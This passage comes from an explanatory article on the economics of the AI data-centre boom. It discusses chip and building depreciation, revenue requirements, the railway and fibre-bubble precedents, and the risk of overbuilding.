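None of these rates comes from resale prices, and a shortage can keep old chips valuable for longer. Chip rents rose about 30% in early 2026, which the table's steady declines would not predict. In a glut, chips could lose value faster than these rates suggest.

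The chips could stay in use even if they were worth little. A data centre costs little to run compared with what it costs to build, so someone who bought one cheaply from a bankrupt owner could keep the old chips running and charge very low prices. Where electricity is scarce, though, the new owner might replace them sooner, because newer chips could do more with the same power.

Chip life also affects how much customers need to pay before any crash. Suppose the buildings and power supply last 20 years, investors want a 10% return, and half of revenue is left after running costs. Then 183 gigawatts would require revenue of $4.7 trillion a year if chips lasted three years, $3.3 trillion if five, and $2.5 trillion if eight. Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.7 trillion corresponds to a chip life of just over four years in this simplified calculation.

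Buildings last longer than chips but can also become outdated. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 142. Many older data centres would need expensive changes to their cooling and power systems to house them. Today's buildings could have the same problem with later chips.

The grid connection may be the most durable part of the campus. New users often wait years for one, and a substation can supply another industry or whatever equipment replaces today's chips. But power infrastructure makes up only 5% of the campus's cost, so a crash would leave behind a much smaller share of the original investment than the railway crashes did.

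Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that research on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, could also support later innovation if the boom collapsed. The article describes how American railways became highly concentrated after 1873, with seven financial groups controlling two thirds of the track by the early 1900s. If the strongest hyperscalers bought failed rivals' campuses, they might likewise keep more of the benefit.

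### Profitable buyers and scarce capacity

The main reason to expect this boom to end differently is that the largest buyers already make a great deal of money. Many American railways and new fibre companies had to borrow against traffic that did not yet exist. The five hyperscalers bring in over $700 billion a year, mostly from established businesses. S&P also says that operating cash flow has paid for this cycle, unlike the dot-com boom, although its forecasts show that cash flow is no longer enough.

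Customers also want more computing than companies can supply. Chip rental prices have risen and data centres are opening late, whereas American fibre networks in 2001 used only about 3% of their active capacity. A data centre can also switch to work for another customer, even one in a different city, while a railway to Harrogate could serve only people going there. Several companies can still overestimate the same total demand, but they are less likely to leave a data centre unused because they built it in the wrong place.

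### Why those advantages may not last

A profitable company can still make a bad investment. British railway investors in the 1840s saw rising dividends from established lines and paid for new ones that earned much less. Similarly, advertising profits can pay for a data centre but don't show that the data centre will earn a good return.

Gartner, a research firm, estimates that American AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, but expects them to receive less than $3.6 trillion. British railways in 1851 also earned less than half of what their investors had needed. Gartner's result depends on its assumptions about investment and returns, and Anthropic's recent growth shows that revenue forecasts can quickly become outdated.

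Falling prices make the target harder to reach. OECD researchers found that the quality-adjusted price of text models fell almost 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. At that rate, companies have to sell about twice as much each year to keep revenue level, and about 3.7 times as much to raise it by 80%.

Some of the apparent demand also comes from companies within the industry. In a BIS sample covering 2021 to 2025, other companies in the AI supply chain provided 55% of the disclosed investment that American AI companies received. Nearly half of the investment between such companies went to an existing customer or supplier. One large laboratory cutting its orders could hurt its cloud provider, the data centre's owner and their lenders at once.

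A glut could still follow today's shortage. Solar companies built too many factories after silicon ran short in 2008, and AI companies are now ordering campuses that will open several years after the shortage that prompted them. Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI to follow the usual property cycle, in which developers eventually build too much and prices collapse. Rapid growth in demand could delay that for years, but a company that ordered capacity for 80% annual growth would have too much even if demand grew 40% a year.
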